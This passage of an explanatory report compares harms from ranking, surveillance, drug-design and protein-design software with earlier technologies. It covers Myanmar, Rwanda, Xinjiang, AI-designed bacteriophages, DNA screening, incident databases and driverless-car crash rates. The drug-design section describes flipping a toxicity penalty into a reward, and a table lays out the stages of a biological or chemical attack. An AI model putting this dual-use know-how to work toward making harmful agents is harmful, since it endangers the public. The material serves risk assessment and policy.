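3. The software multiplies each estimate by a weight that the company has chosen and adds the results into a score.
4. It shows the posts with the highest scores first.
5. It records what the user does, which supplies new training data, and each share makes the post available to more people.

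Suppose a like has a weight of 1, and a comment or a share has a weight of 5:

| | Report on the harvest | False rumour of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a like** | 10 per cent | 4 per cent |
| **Chance of a comment** | 1 per cent | 6 per cent |
| **Chance of a share** | 1 per cent | 4 per cent |
| **Score** | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The rumour ranks first even though fewer people like it. Nobody has to program the software to favour rumours, and an angry comment objecting to the post raises its score as much as a comment agreeing with it.

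A small change in prominence can have a large effect on how far a post spreads. If 30 people see each share and 4 per cent of them reshare it, each share leads to 1.2 more. If ranking puts the post lower and only 20 people see each share, it leads to 0.8 more. Starting from 100 shares, the tenth round of resharing produces about 620 shares in the first case and about 11 in the second. Real posts do not spread this regularly, since people eventually run out of friends who haven't seen them.

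### What Facebook carried in Myanmar

Few people in Myanmar had internet access before 2014, when competition between telephone companies made SIM cards cheap. By 2018 the country had about 20 million Facebook users, and for many of them Facebook was effectively the internet. On 25 August 2017 Rohingya militants attacked about 30 police posts, and the army responded by burning villages and killing civilians. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh within a year. In 2018 the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar called an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative.

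The mission found that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. The mission tested the company's response by reporting a post, shared more than 1,000 times, that called a human rights defender a traitor. Facebook answered four times that the post did not break its rules, and it did not reply when the mission wrote to an official company address. The post came down several weeks later, and only because a contact at Facebook helped.

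Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts in early 2015. Reuters also found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims still on the site. Facebook's automatic English translation turned one call to kill Muslims into a sentence about a rainbow, so staff who relied on it would have seen nothing wrong with the post.

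Some of the incitement was organised. The New York Times reported in 2018 that as many as 700 people had worked on a military operation that set up pages about pop stars and other entertainment, built an audience and then used the pages to spread propaganda. In August 2018 Facebook removed military-linked accounts and pages that almost 12 million people followed.

Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Facebook hired to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, also concluded in 2018 that people had used the platform to incite violence. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to prevent this. David Madden, a technology entrepreneur in Myanmar, told Reuters that in 2015 he had warned staff at the company's headquarters that Facebook could play the role radio had played in Rwanda's genocide. The people who wrote the posts deliberately misused the platform. Under the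 definition used here, Facebook was reckless to run it in Myanmar with so few moderators after such warnings, although nobody at the company wanted the violence.

### How much ranking added

None of this establishes how much of the violence was caused by content ranking. The UN mission asked for an independent investigation of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and Facebook's consultants said the link between the posts and violence was not fully understood.

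Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya, and that the company had substantially contributed to the abuses against them. Much of its evidence came from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed in 2021. In one, company researchers wrote that features such as recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform. According to another, more than 70 per cent of the views of a video by Wirathu, an extremist monk in Myanmar, came from the software that suggests what to watch next.

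The video is direct evidence that recommendation software spread anti-Muslim content in Myanmar, but one video cannot show how ranking affected the 2017 violence. Some of the internal research was also about other countries or later years. Facebook made its best-known ranking change, which gave comments and shares much more weight, in January 2018, after most of the Rohingya had fled.

Some of the incitement did not depend on ranking. In September 2017, people forwarded chain messages directly to one another on Facebook Messenger, warning Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack and Muslims that Buddhists were. The army also gave its soldiers orders, and it had driven out the Rohingya before. About 200,000 fled to Bangladesh in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992. Riots in 2012 displaced around 140,000 people inside Myanmar, when hardly anyone there used Facebook. The platform seems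 more likely to have affected how many civilians took part in or approved of the violence than whether the army carried it out.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that attacks on refugees in Germany rose with anti-refugee posts on Facebook, mainly in areas where people used the platform heavily, and that this link weakened during internet and Facebook outages. Their study measures the effect of the platform rather than its ranking, since a chronological feed would still carry such posts. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested ranking more directly in an experiment published in 2023, which gave some American users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources, and the researchers detected no significant change in their political attitudes. The effect of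 ranking could have been larger in Myanmar in 2017, which had far fewer moderators and a much less free press than the United States in 2020.

### Radio in Rwanda

In 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 people in about 100 days, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM urged listeners to take part and sometimes broadcast the names and whereabouts of people to kill. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated the station's effect in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014).

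He compared Rwandan villages that had a clear line to one of RTLM's two transmitters with similar villages where hills blocked the signal. The location of the hills was unrelated to the government's plans, so after allowing for differences such as altitude and distance from the transmitter, he could treat reception as roughly random. He measured violence by the number of people from each village whom Rwanda later prosecuted for taking part in it.

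He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 per cent of the total, to the broadcasts. Part of the effect was in villages without reception, because militias recruited in one village drew in people from the next. He estimated that these spillovers caused more militia violence than listening did directly.

The political scientist Scott Straus argued in 2007 that the station mattered less than many people assumed. Most of the convicted perpetrators he interviewed described pressure from men in their own communities rather than orders from the radio, and many of the most inflammatory broadcasts came after much of the killing. But perpetrators may not know what influenced them, and a broadcast can lead one man to recruit others who never heard it. Gordon Danning objected in 2018 that studies of this kind measure whether a station was available, not whether anybody listened. Prosecutions are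 also an imperfect measure of violence, since some killers escaped trial and courts tried some innocent people.

Nobody has produced an estimate of this quality for Facebook in Myanmar. A researcher would need something that varied the ranking of posts from place to place for reasons unrelated to the violence, and Facebook holds most of the necessary data. The Rwandan figure cannot simply be applied to Facebook's ranking of posts, because it measures the effect of an entire radio station, not the effect of the order in which the station broadcast its programmes.

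### Lawsuits over Myanmar and Ethiopia

In December 2021 Rohingya refugees sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in California for at least $150 billion. They argued that it had designed a defective product that promoted hatred. A federal judge dismissed the case because they had filed it too late, and they appealed. She did not rule on what the ranking software had caused.

In October 2021, nearly a year into the war in northern Ethiopia, Facebook posts accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, of helping rebels and revealed where he lived. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts. Gunmen shot the professor outside his home on 3 November. In December 2022 his son and two other petitioners sued Meta in Nairobi, where a contractor employed moderators for the region. They asked the court to order Meta to change its ranking software, hire more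 moderators and create compensation funds of about $2 billion. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but in April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case, without addressing whether Meta was at fault.

In 2007 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for Rwanda upheld a conviction of Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of the radio station RTLM, because he had failed to prevent or punish incitement by the station's staff. That reasoning does not easily extend to Meta, which employed none of the people who wrote the posts in Myanmar or Ethiopia. Whether a company is liable for promoting its users' posts is a newer legal question.

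### Officials, people watched and speed

Xinjiang used an enormous number of officials, even though automation is often expected to let a few control a large population. China's foreign ministry said in a 2020 statement, cited by OHCHR, that about 1.1 million officials had "paired up" with 1.6 million local people through home stays and visits. That is about one official for every 24 residents of the region, though most visited for only a few days at a time. East Germany's secret police, known for labour-intensive surveillance, had roughly one employee or informant for every 60 people in 1989.

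The platform created work because officials had to follow up every flag in person. One official complained that colleagues had worked so hard for it that their eyes were red. The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, which let superiors monitor them. So far, software has made officials easier to direct, but they are still needed. Better models could change that by doing more of the questioning and checking, which is one reason some writers fear that such surveillance could make a dictatorship permanent.

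The clearest change was in how many people the police could watch at once. Another bulletin in the China Cables contained an order for officials to screen everyone in Xinjiang who used Zapya, a file-sharing app, almost two million people. Informants and clerks with card indexes could not have picked out that many people by the software on their phones. On this measure, the harm was larger than the older methods would probably have allowed. Neither yardstick for catastrophe counts this harm, because both are stated in deaths, injuries and money rather than years of detention.

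Content ranking does not clearly spread incitement faster than radio. A broadcast reaches every listener at once, and the killing in Rwanda was faster and far larger than in Myanmar. But the Rwandan station RTLM needed transmitters, money and the government's tolerance, while a Facebook user needs only a phone. Ranking software may give a stranger's rumour an audience that once required a radio station. The posts about Meareg Amare are the strongest evidence in this section that people without these resources can cause such harm, although only one man was killed, and the killing still required gunmen.

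## Drug and protein design software turned to harmful agents

Chemical and biological design tools are the kind of narrow AI most likely to give the means of mass harm to people who don't already have them. Facebook posts spread widely in Myanmar and Ethiopia, but soldiers or gunmen still had to do the killing, whereas a poison gas or an infectious disease can kill without them. If software let people with little training make either one, a small group might kill on a scale that has usually required an army.

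Chemists use machine-learning models to look for medicines, and biologists use them to design proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. No attack is publicly known to have relied on such a model, so the evidence consists of demonstrations, expert assessments and older attacks by people who did not have this software.

### How the software proposes and scores a molecule

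Drug companies have long used computers to search libraries of known chemicals. As *Artificial intelligence in healthcare and medicine* describes, the software predicts which chemicals will bind to a target in the body, so that chemists need to test only the most promising. A generative model can also propose molecules that are in no library. In simplified form it works like this:

1. Developers train a generator on known molecules until it can propose new ones that make chemical sense.
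2. Other models, trained on past laboratory results, predict the properties of each proposal, such as its medical benefit and its toxicity.
3. The software combines the predictions into one score, adding points for benefit and subtracting points for toxicity.
4. It adjusts the generator to propose more molecules like the high scorers, and repeats the process.

The table shows two invented molecules, scored first with toxicity as a penalty and then with toxicity as a reward:

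| | Benefit | Toxicity | Score with the penalty | Score with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Molecule A** | 8 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| **Molecule B** | 7 | 9 | −2 | 16 |

The ranking reverses, although the molecules and predictions stay the same. Developers can't prevent this by leaving out toxicity prediction, because a company needs it to keep its medicines safe.

### The reversed penalty

In 2021 the organisers of a Swiss arms control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug company, to explain how somebody might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's scientists had worked on such software for decades without considering the question, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). To prepare their talk, they changed one of their programs to reward toxicity instead of penalising it.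 Fabio Urbina and his co-authors, one of them from King's, published the result in 2022.

The program produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug design, notes that the candidates included known chemical weapons and new structures that the software predicted would be even more toxic than those weapons. Nobody made or tested any of them, and the scientists withheld the operational details.

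Some accounts of the experiment treat the toxicity of all 40,000 molecules as established. King's College London calls them "highly toxic". *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024), a page from the campaigning Future of Life Institute, also calls them toxic, although it presents the claim that many were deadlier than existing weapons as a prediction. It cites the experiment as proof that the danger "has already been demonstrated". The presence of known weapons on the list suggests that the search was moving toward toxic molecules, but it doesn't show how many of the new structures would be as toxic as predicted, or whether anyone could make them. Learned models are usually least reliable on inputs unlike their training examples, and a molecule predicted to be more toxic than every known poison is likely to be such an input. The scientists did demonstrate that redirecting the software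 took little work.

Von Csefalvay (2022) replied in *A different shade of grey* that the world already had enough chemical warfare agents, and doubted that a longer list of poisons mattered. The objection is strong if the attacker only wants to kill people, because governments tested the older agents long ago and the new candidates are only guesses. A chemist who made and tested one candidate a week would need almost 770 years to finish the list. An attacker would start at the top, but each attempt would still take skilled and dangerous work that the software had not done.

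Urbina and his co-authors proposed modest remedies. They wanted developers to offer models through a controlled interface, so that someone could monitor their use, and they suggested a hotline for reporting suspicious work. They also asked universities to teach computing students about misuse, because nobody had taught the authors to think about it.

### What biological tools could do in early 2025

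The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, assessed biological design tools in a study for the Department of Defense. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) considers three harmful uses:

| Use | Could the tools do it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Designing toxins and other single molecules** | Yes | Harm would probably stay local |
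| **Making an existing pathogen more harmful** | Only in part, by modelling a few specific features | Too little data, and too many interacting causes |
| **Designing a new virus** | No | No known dataset could train such a model |

The order reflects how many requirements a design must meet. A toxin is one molecule and harms only the people it reaches. A virus has to enter cells, copy itself, survive the body's defences and reach another host, and a change that helps with one of these may hinder another.

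It also reflects the available data. AlphaFold, the best-known protein model, learned to predict protein shapes by training on about 200,000 structures that scientists had worked out by experiment. No comparable collection covers what makes a virus severe or contagious. The committee therefore regarded new datasets as the earliest sign of a new capability, and recommended an "if-then" strategy in which the government would reassess the risk when particular data or models appeared. One trigger was a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus able to copy itself.

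### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

Six months after the National Academies published their study in March 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported that AI had designed working viruses. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* covered the result before other scientists had reviewed it.

The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and not people. The scientists used models called Evo, which are trained on DNA much as language models are trained on text, and gave them a well-studied natural bacteriophage as a starting point. The models generated thousands of complete genomes. The team filtered these for traits such a virus should have, built nearly 300, tested them on *E. coli* bacteria and found that 16 worked. Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) reports that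 a few outperformed the natural virus in laboratory tests, and that a mixture of the 16 overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. Doctors may one day use such mixtures when antibiotics fail.

The 2025 assessment is now partly out of date, because an AI tool has designed a working new virus, although it had a natural template to follow. Whether the result meets the committee's trigger depends on the word "predictably", and a success rate of one in 19 is only weakly predictable. The developers had also excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the models' training data. The experiment provides no evidence about whether AI can design a disease that is severe in people or spreads between them, and the committee found that the data for doing so were missing.

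Still, *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* notes that the result raised concerns about similar work on other small viruses, and Scientific American wrote that the advance might pose "immense danger to human health". How soon such a danger could arise depends partly on how much harder the work becomes with longer genomes. CAS, a chemical information service, argues that building and testing such viruses is now the main obstacle to using them in medicine, because as genomes get longer, the number of designs scientists must try rises much faster than the cost of computing.

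As a rough calculation, suppose a genome twice as long works only if both halves do, and each half has the same one-in-19 chance. About one design in 350 would then work, or about one in 6,600 for a genome three times as long. Better models would improve these odds, and the halves of a real genome are not independent, but at today's success rate the laboratory work would soon become unmanageable as genomes get longer.

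Brian Hie, who leads the Stanford work, has made Evo 2 free to download. He accepts that bad actors could use modified versions, but argues that natural pathogens are a greater risk because they are easier to obtain and produce, and that AI will also help defend against them. He has a stake in the question, though history so far supports him on natural pathogens. His argument is weaker for the future, because the tools will improve while natural pathogens stay about as dangerous as they are now.

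### From a design to mass harm

A design on a computer harms nobody. An attacker also has to get through four further stages:

| Stage | What it involves | Effect of design software |
|---|---|---|
| **Design** | Choosing or inventing an agent | Much shorter |
| **Materials** | Obtaining chemicals, organisms or DNA | Little |
| **Production** | Making enough of it without harming the makers | Little so far |
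| **Testing** | Finding out whether it works | Predictions replace some experiments |
| **Delivery** | Getting it to many people | Little |

The National Academies found that the tools help most with ideas and design and do not necessarily make physical production easier. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that someone has to make and evaluate an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it has any effect.

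Design software can be nearly useless to an attacker who copies a known agent but important to one who wants something new. Invented percentages show why. Suppose either attacker has only a 2.5 per cent chance of getting through the other four stages. If the attacker copying a known agent already has a 90 per cent chance of getting the design right, the overall chance of success is 2.25 per cent, and perfect software raises it only to 2.5 per cent. For the attacker who wants something new, software might raise the chance of a good design from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. That makes success 50 times likelier, but the overall chance is still only 1.25 per cent because the other stages have not changed.

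Contagious agents are the main exception to this scheme, because infected people do much of the delivery. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, above Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a global catastrophe. A chemical attack would need enormous quantities to kill that many people. The worst case therefore depends on designing contagious agents, which was what design tools were least able to do in 2025, though they have since made some progress.

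### Three cases without design software

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried both kinds of weapon. On 20 March 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000, according to Fox News. Most of the injuries were mild, but about 50 people were severely hurt, so the attack just passes California's threshold. The cult had earlier killed eight people in a nerve gas attack in the city of Matsumoto.

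The cult had trained chemists, plenty of money and a purpose-built chemical plant. Police left it alone for years, which gave it time for the trial and error that Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, consider essential to such a project. Governments had known about this type of gas for decades, so the cult did not need to design a new agent. Flaws in production and delivery limited the toll in Tokyo, where the gas was impure and the members had only a crude way of releasing it.

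Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed completely, as NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a Tokyo rooftop, but the strain was a harmless kind used in animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the research on the cult, explained the contrast with its chemical work in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). A trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab".

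The person behind the American anthrax letters of 2001 apparently had that feel. An earlier National Academies review counts 22 cases between 4 October and 20 November, five of them fatal, and about 32,000 people who began taking antibiotics as a precaution. The FBI spent 600,000 investigator hours on the case. In 2010 it concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory, had carried out the attacks alone, as Pruitt recounts for the History channel. Ivins had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. The National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

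If the FBI was right, expertise and laboratory access allowed one man to do what a rich cult could not. The number of deaths was low because the letters reached few people. Twenty of the 22 people who fell ill handled mail or worked where contaminated mail arrived.

In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. By then Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had admitted that the military was responsible. The release was accidental, but it was possible because the state had already learned to produce the spores, in a programme that also stockpiled smallpox and drug-resistant plague, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard.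 The wind carried the spores over the southern edge of the city rather than its centre, which limited the death toll.

The people behind all three incidents used well-known agents, so they didn't need to design one. The cult had trouble making and releasing its weapons, the letters reached few people, and only a government had dangerous material in bulk. Each incident killed fewer people than the lorry attack in Nice. On this record, software that shortens the design stage would have changed little, but three cases involving familiar agents can't show what someone would do with an unfamiliar one.

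### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories usually buy DNA from specialist companies. A careful supplier compares each order with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering. This screening is useful because it happens after someone has designed a sequence on a computer but before the supplier makes the DNA.

Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists built a virus from synthetic genetic material, and to the screening software that private organisations developed over the next few years. A 2025 study in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found a gap in this screening, which providers then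 patched.

In the United States screening is now becoming compulsory for some buyers. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains its main requirements:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
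- Those suppliers must check orders with software that a federal standards agency has verified, and must also check their customers.
- The suppliers and the screening services must report suspicious orders.
- Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers this workable but too narrow, because it does not bind privately funded buyers, and too easy for a later president to revise. Two bills before Congress would go further. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) notes that leaders of American companies that make DNA signed it too. Industries rarely ask to be regulated, but according to the new policy's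 preamble, responsible suppliers have had to compete with firms that skip the checks.

The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on similar measures. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, since foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories.

The new policy places its duties on suppliers and buyers, not on the developers of design tools. A separate American policy of July 2026 on dangerous biological research also does not restrict most purely computational work, the Congressional Research Service reports. This fits the history above, in which attackers failed at the later stages. But this approach depends heavily on good screening, and DNA screening does not address chemical weapons. Those fall under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the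 use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including chemicals invented after governments signed it.

### Is expertise still the barrier?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has interviewed scientists from the former American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. In Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, she says that people imagine new technologies developing smoothly and ignore the difficulties their users face. Aum Shinrikyo had these difficulties, and its members would not have learned to grow bacteria from a better design.

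The narrow tools are also hard to use. For Transformer's article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a protein in AlphaFold's public database and could make little sense of the results. Someone who can judge whether a design is good probably has much of the training needed to do harm without these tools.

Other experts think the barrier is falling. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* describes a "de-skilling effect", in which software that plans experiments and predicts their results does work that once took years of training. On this view, small groups could gain capabilities that only governments and specialist institutions used to have. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* says that advancing AI is likely to lower barriers for malicious actors, and the open letter of June 2026 describes "a real possibility" that barriers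 of knowledge "will meaningfully erode".

Much of the evidence for this second view comes from general-purpose models. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. The neuroscientist who struggled with AlphaFold's database found that a chatbot could explain its terms. A chatbot could therefore help people use a narrow tool they could not have used alone, and the two together may be more dangerous than separate assessments would suggest. But answering questions about a procedure is not the same as carrying it out, and Danzig argued that a written description does not convey the skill.

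The two sides disagree more about the next few years than about the present. An expert quoted in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, said that without intervention the risk was likely to be much greater in a year. But plenty of hurdles remained, according to the article. The evidence so far suggests that expertise and production are still the barrier to mass harm. It is much weaker support for expecting this to last, because part of the 2025 assessment was out of date within six months.

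Laboratory trials would give better evidence than further computer tests of whether AI tools make it easier for beginners to produce harmful agents. In controlled trials, beginners could attempt harmless versions of the relevant tasks, some with AI tools and some without. If the group with the tools succeeded much more often at the physical work, that would show the tools were making production easier. Better planning alone would mean that production was still an obstacle. The trials would need to be repeated as the models improved, and to include people using a chatbot and a design tool together.

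The share of designs that work is another measure. If it rose well above one in 19 and stayed there for longer genomes of harmless viruses, the testing stage would be shrinking too. Automated laboratories also matter, since the National Academies expect they could ease the building and testing that software has so far left to people. The new American reporting rules should also produce some direct evidence. If suppliers began to report serious attempts by people with no scientific background, that would be the clearest sign that new people were trying to cause this kind of harm, though not that they could have succeeded.

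## How often automated systems cause harm, compared with people

No known attack has relied on drug-design software, and faulty flight software brought down two airliners, but neither fact shows how often such software causes harm. Comparing software with people requires counting the harmful events and measuring how much the software was used, then doing the same for people who do the job without it. Two public databases are attempts to count the events, but for most kinds of narrow AI nobody has measured use or collected the equivalent figures for people.

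### What the incident databases count

Booth (2026), in TIME, describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports about AI that went wrong. According to Our World in Data, it covers cases in which AI systems "caused or nearly caused harm". *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database's numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. Each event gets one number, whatever its size, so the missile strike on the school in Minab counts as one incident, as does a system reportedly skipping some graduates' names at an Arizona college ceremony.

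The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and more automated count, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor searches these groups for incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have. In September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards. One entry from that month was a warning by China's minister of state security about AI and national security, which harmed nobody. The OECD's total is more than ten times the other database's, although both draw on the news, so the count depends heavily on how an incident is defined.

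Booth writes that reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50 per cent year on year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed 2024's by October. TechRound (2026) counts 346 for all of 2025, 179 of them involving deepfakes (faked images, video or voices). Deepfake tools became cheap in those years, so some of the growth in reports probably reflects a real increase in incidents.

Some of the increase in recorded incidents comes from how people fill the databases. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, compared with 108 between November and January. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because Atherton searched for earlier cases there. He warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs. Other entries in the batch describe events from 2021 and 2023, so the totals for past years are still growing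 too.

The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a different method for the period before November 2024, so the series has a break there. The amount of news about AI has also changed, and the OECD notes that incidents seem to attract more attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A newspaper that runs twice as many stories about AI will probably run more about its failures, even if the systems fail no more often.

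Even the proportion of incidents recorded as deliberate has varied widely. In 2021 Williams and Yampolskiy found malice in fewer than a tenth of the reports they examined. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries in the AI Incident Database, at one point tagged 51 per cent as intentional. This is probably because scams and deepfakes now fill much of the database, though people may have become more malicious. Only 18 of Atherton's 148 entries concern cars, robots and other physical machines, and eight concern public power, civil rights or automated decisions by institutions. The databases are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but not how often narrow AI fails.

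### The cases side by side

The table lists the main cases with their comparators in italics. The last column shows which standard for catastrophe each case meets, California's or Bostrom and Cirkovic's global one. Harm spread over months or years counts as one incident. Deaths are the total for each event, even if software played only a small part. A dash means a figure is missing or does not apply.

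| Case | Software | Deliberate? | Deaths | Money | People affected | First harm to stop | Yardstick met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Fixed rules | Reckless | 346 | $1.1 billion (2025 legal deal) | – | 4½ months | California |
| *DC-10 cargo door, 1972–74* | None | Reckless | 346 | – | – | 21 months | California |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Fixed rules | No | 0 | $1 trillion, mostly regained | – | Minutes | Neither |
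| *Stock market crash, 1987* | Simple rules that people carried out | No | – | Dow down 22.6% | – | 1 day | California |
| *Financial crisis, 2008* | Risk models, in a secondary role | Warnings ignored | – | A few trillion to over $10 trillion | – | Over a year | Global, at the top estimate |
| North American blackout, 2003 | Fixed rules | No | About 90 (estimate) | $4–10 billion | 50 million | Up to 4 days | California |
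| *Northeast blackout, 1965* | None | No | – | – | 30 million | Up to 13 hours | Unknown |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Fixed rules | No | – | $5.4 billion | 8.5 million computers | About 10 days | California |
| Robodebt, 2015–19 | Fixed rules | Reckless | 3 or more reported suicides | A$2.4 billion | 381,000 refunded | About 4 years | Disputed |
| Dutch childcare affair, to 2019 | Partly learned | Unclear | – | Nearly €12 billion | Over 43,000 | At least 6 years | Disputed |
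| Post Office, 1999–2019 | Fixed rules | Reckless | 13 suicides, link possible | £1.73 billion | About 1,000 convicted | Up to 20 years | Disputed |
| Lavender, from 2023 | Learned | Reckless, if the sources are right | Unknown | – | Up to 37,000 marked | – | Unknown |
| Minab school strike, 2026 | Partly learned, role unproven | Unknown | Over 150 | – | – | One strike | California |
| *Iran Air 655, 1988* | Fixed rules, data correct | No | 290 | – | – | One attack | California |
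| Xinjiang detentions, from 2016 | Mainly fixed rules | Yes | – | – | Up to 1 million detained | About 3 years, by China's account | Neither counts detention |
| *Dutch population registers, 1941–44* | None | Yes | About 102,000 | – | About 107,000 deported | Over 2 years | California |
| Facebook in Myanmar, 2017 | Learned | Users yes, company reckless | Up to 10,000, perhaps more | – | Over 700,000 fled | About a year | California |
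| *Radio in Rwanda, 1994* | None | Yes | At least 500,000 | – | – | About 100 days | California |
| Drug-design test, 2021 | Learned | Demonstration only | 0 | – | – | – | Neither |
| *Tokyo subway attack, 1995* | None | Yes | 13 | – | Over 6,000 injured | 1 day | California |

In the three disputed cases, the answer depends on whether the cost of redress counts as a loss. Only the 2008 crisis comes near the global threshold, and software played a secondary part in it. Learned models appear in only a few rows, and nobody has established how much of the harm in any of those cases the model itself caused. How long the harm lasted seems to have depended more on how visible it was than on the kind of software.

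Adding more rows to this table would not give a rate of harm, because nearly every case was chosen for having gone badly wrong. The table leaves out the flights that landed safely and the benefits that agencies paid correctly. Michigan's review of its own fraud findings came closer to giving a rate, but road vehicles offer a much better comparison.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

American states record the crashes that people report to the police, and the federal government estimates how many miles people drive. Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet whose driverless taxis rely heavily on learned models, publishes its own mileage. Other companies do not, which makes it impossible to know how often their cars crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund.)

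A fair comparison also needs the same definition of a crash for automated and human drivers. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database stayed roughly level while incidents per mile fell, though neither trend was statistically significant. The rate was 1.67 incidents per million miles, close to the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for American drivers. But the incidents included near misses and came from several places, while the miles came only from California.

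Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, did the matching by hand, using the crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator:

1. Companies filed 1,692 reports between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 977 incidents.
2. They dropped incidents that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road, or happened while a person was driving. They also dropped two without a usable description, which left 736.
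3. They read every description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 159.
4. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars operating without a human driver.
5. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06.

Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 per cent. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles.

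This study is still a preprint. The latest peer-reviewed comparison is a 2025 paper by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. They found 96 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections, and no type in which Waymo did significantly worse than people. Waymo has since applied the same general method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, and reports 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anybody and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. For the main types of injury crash, its figures are:

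| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Between vehicles at an intersection** | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| **One vehicle hitting another from behind** | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| **Hitting a pedestrian** | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| **Hitting a cyclist** | 65 | 9 | −86% |
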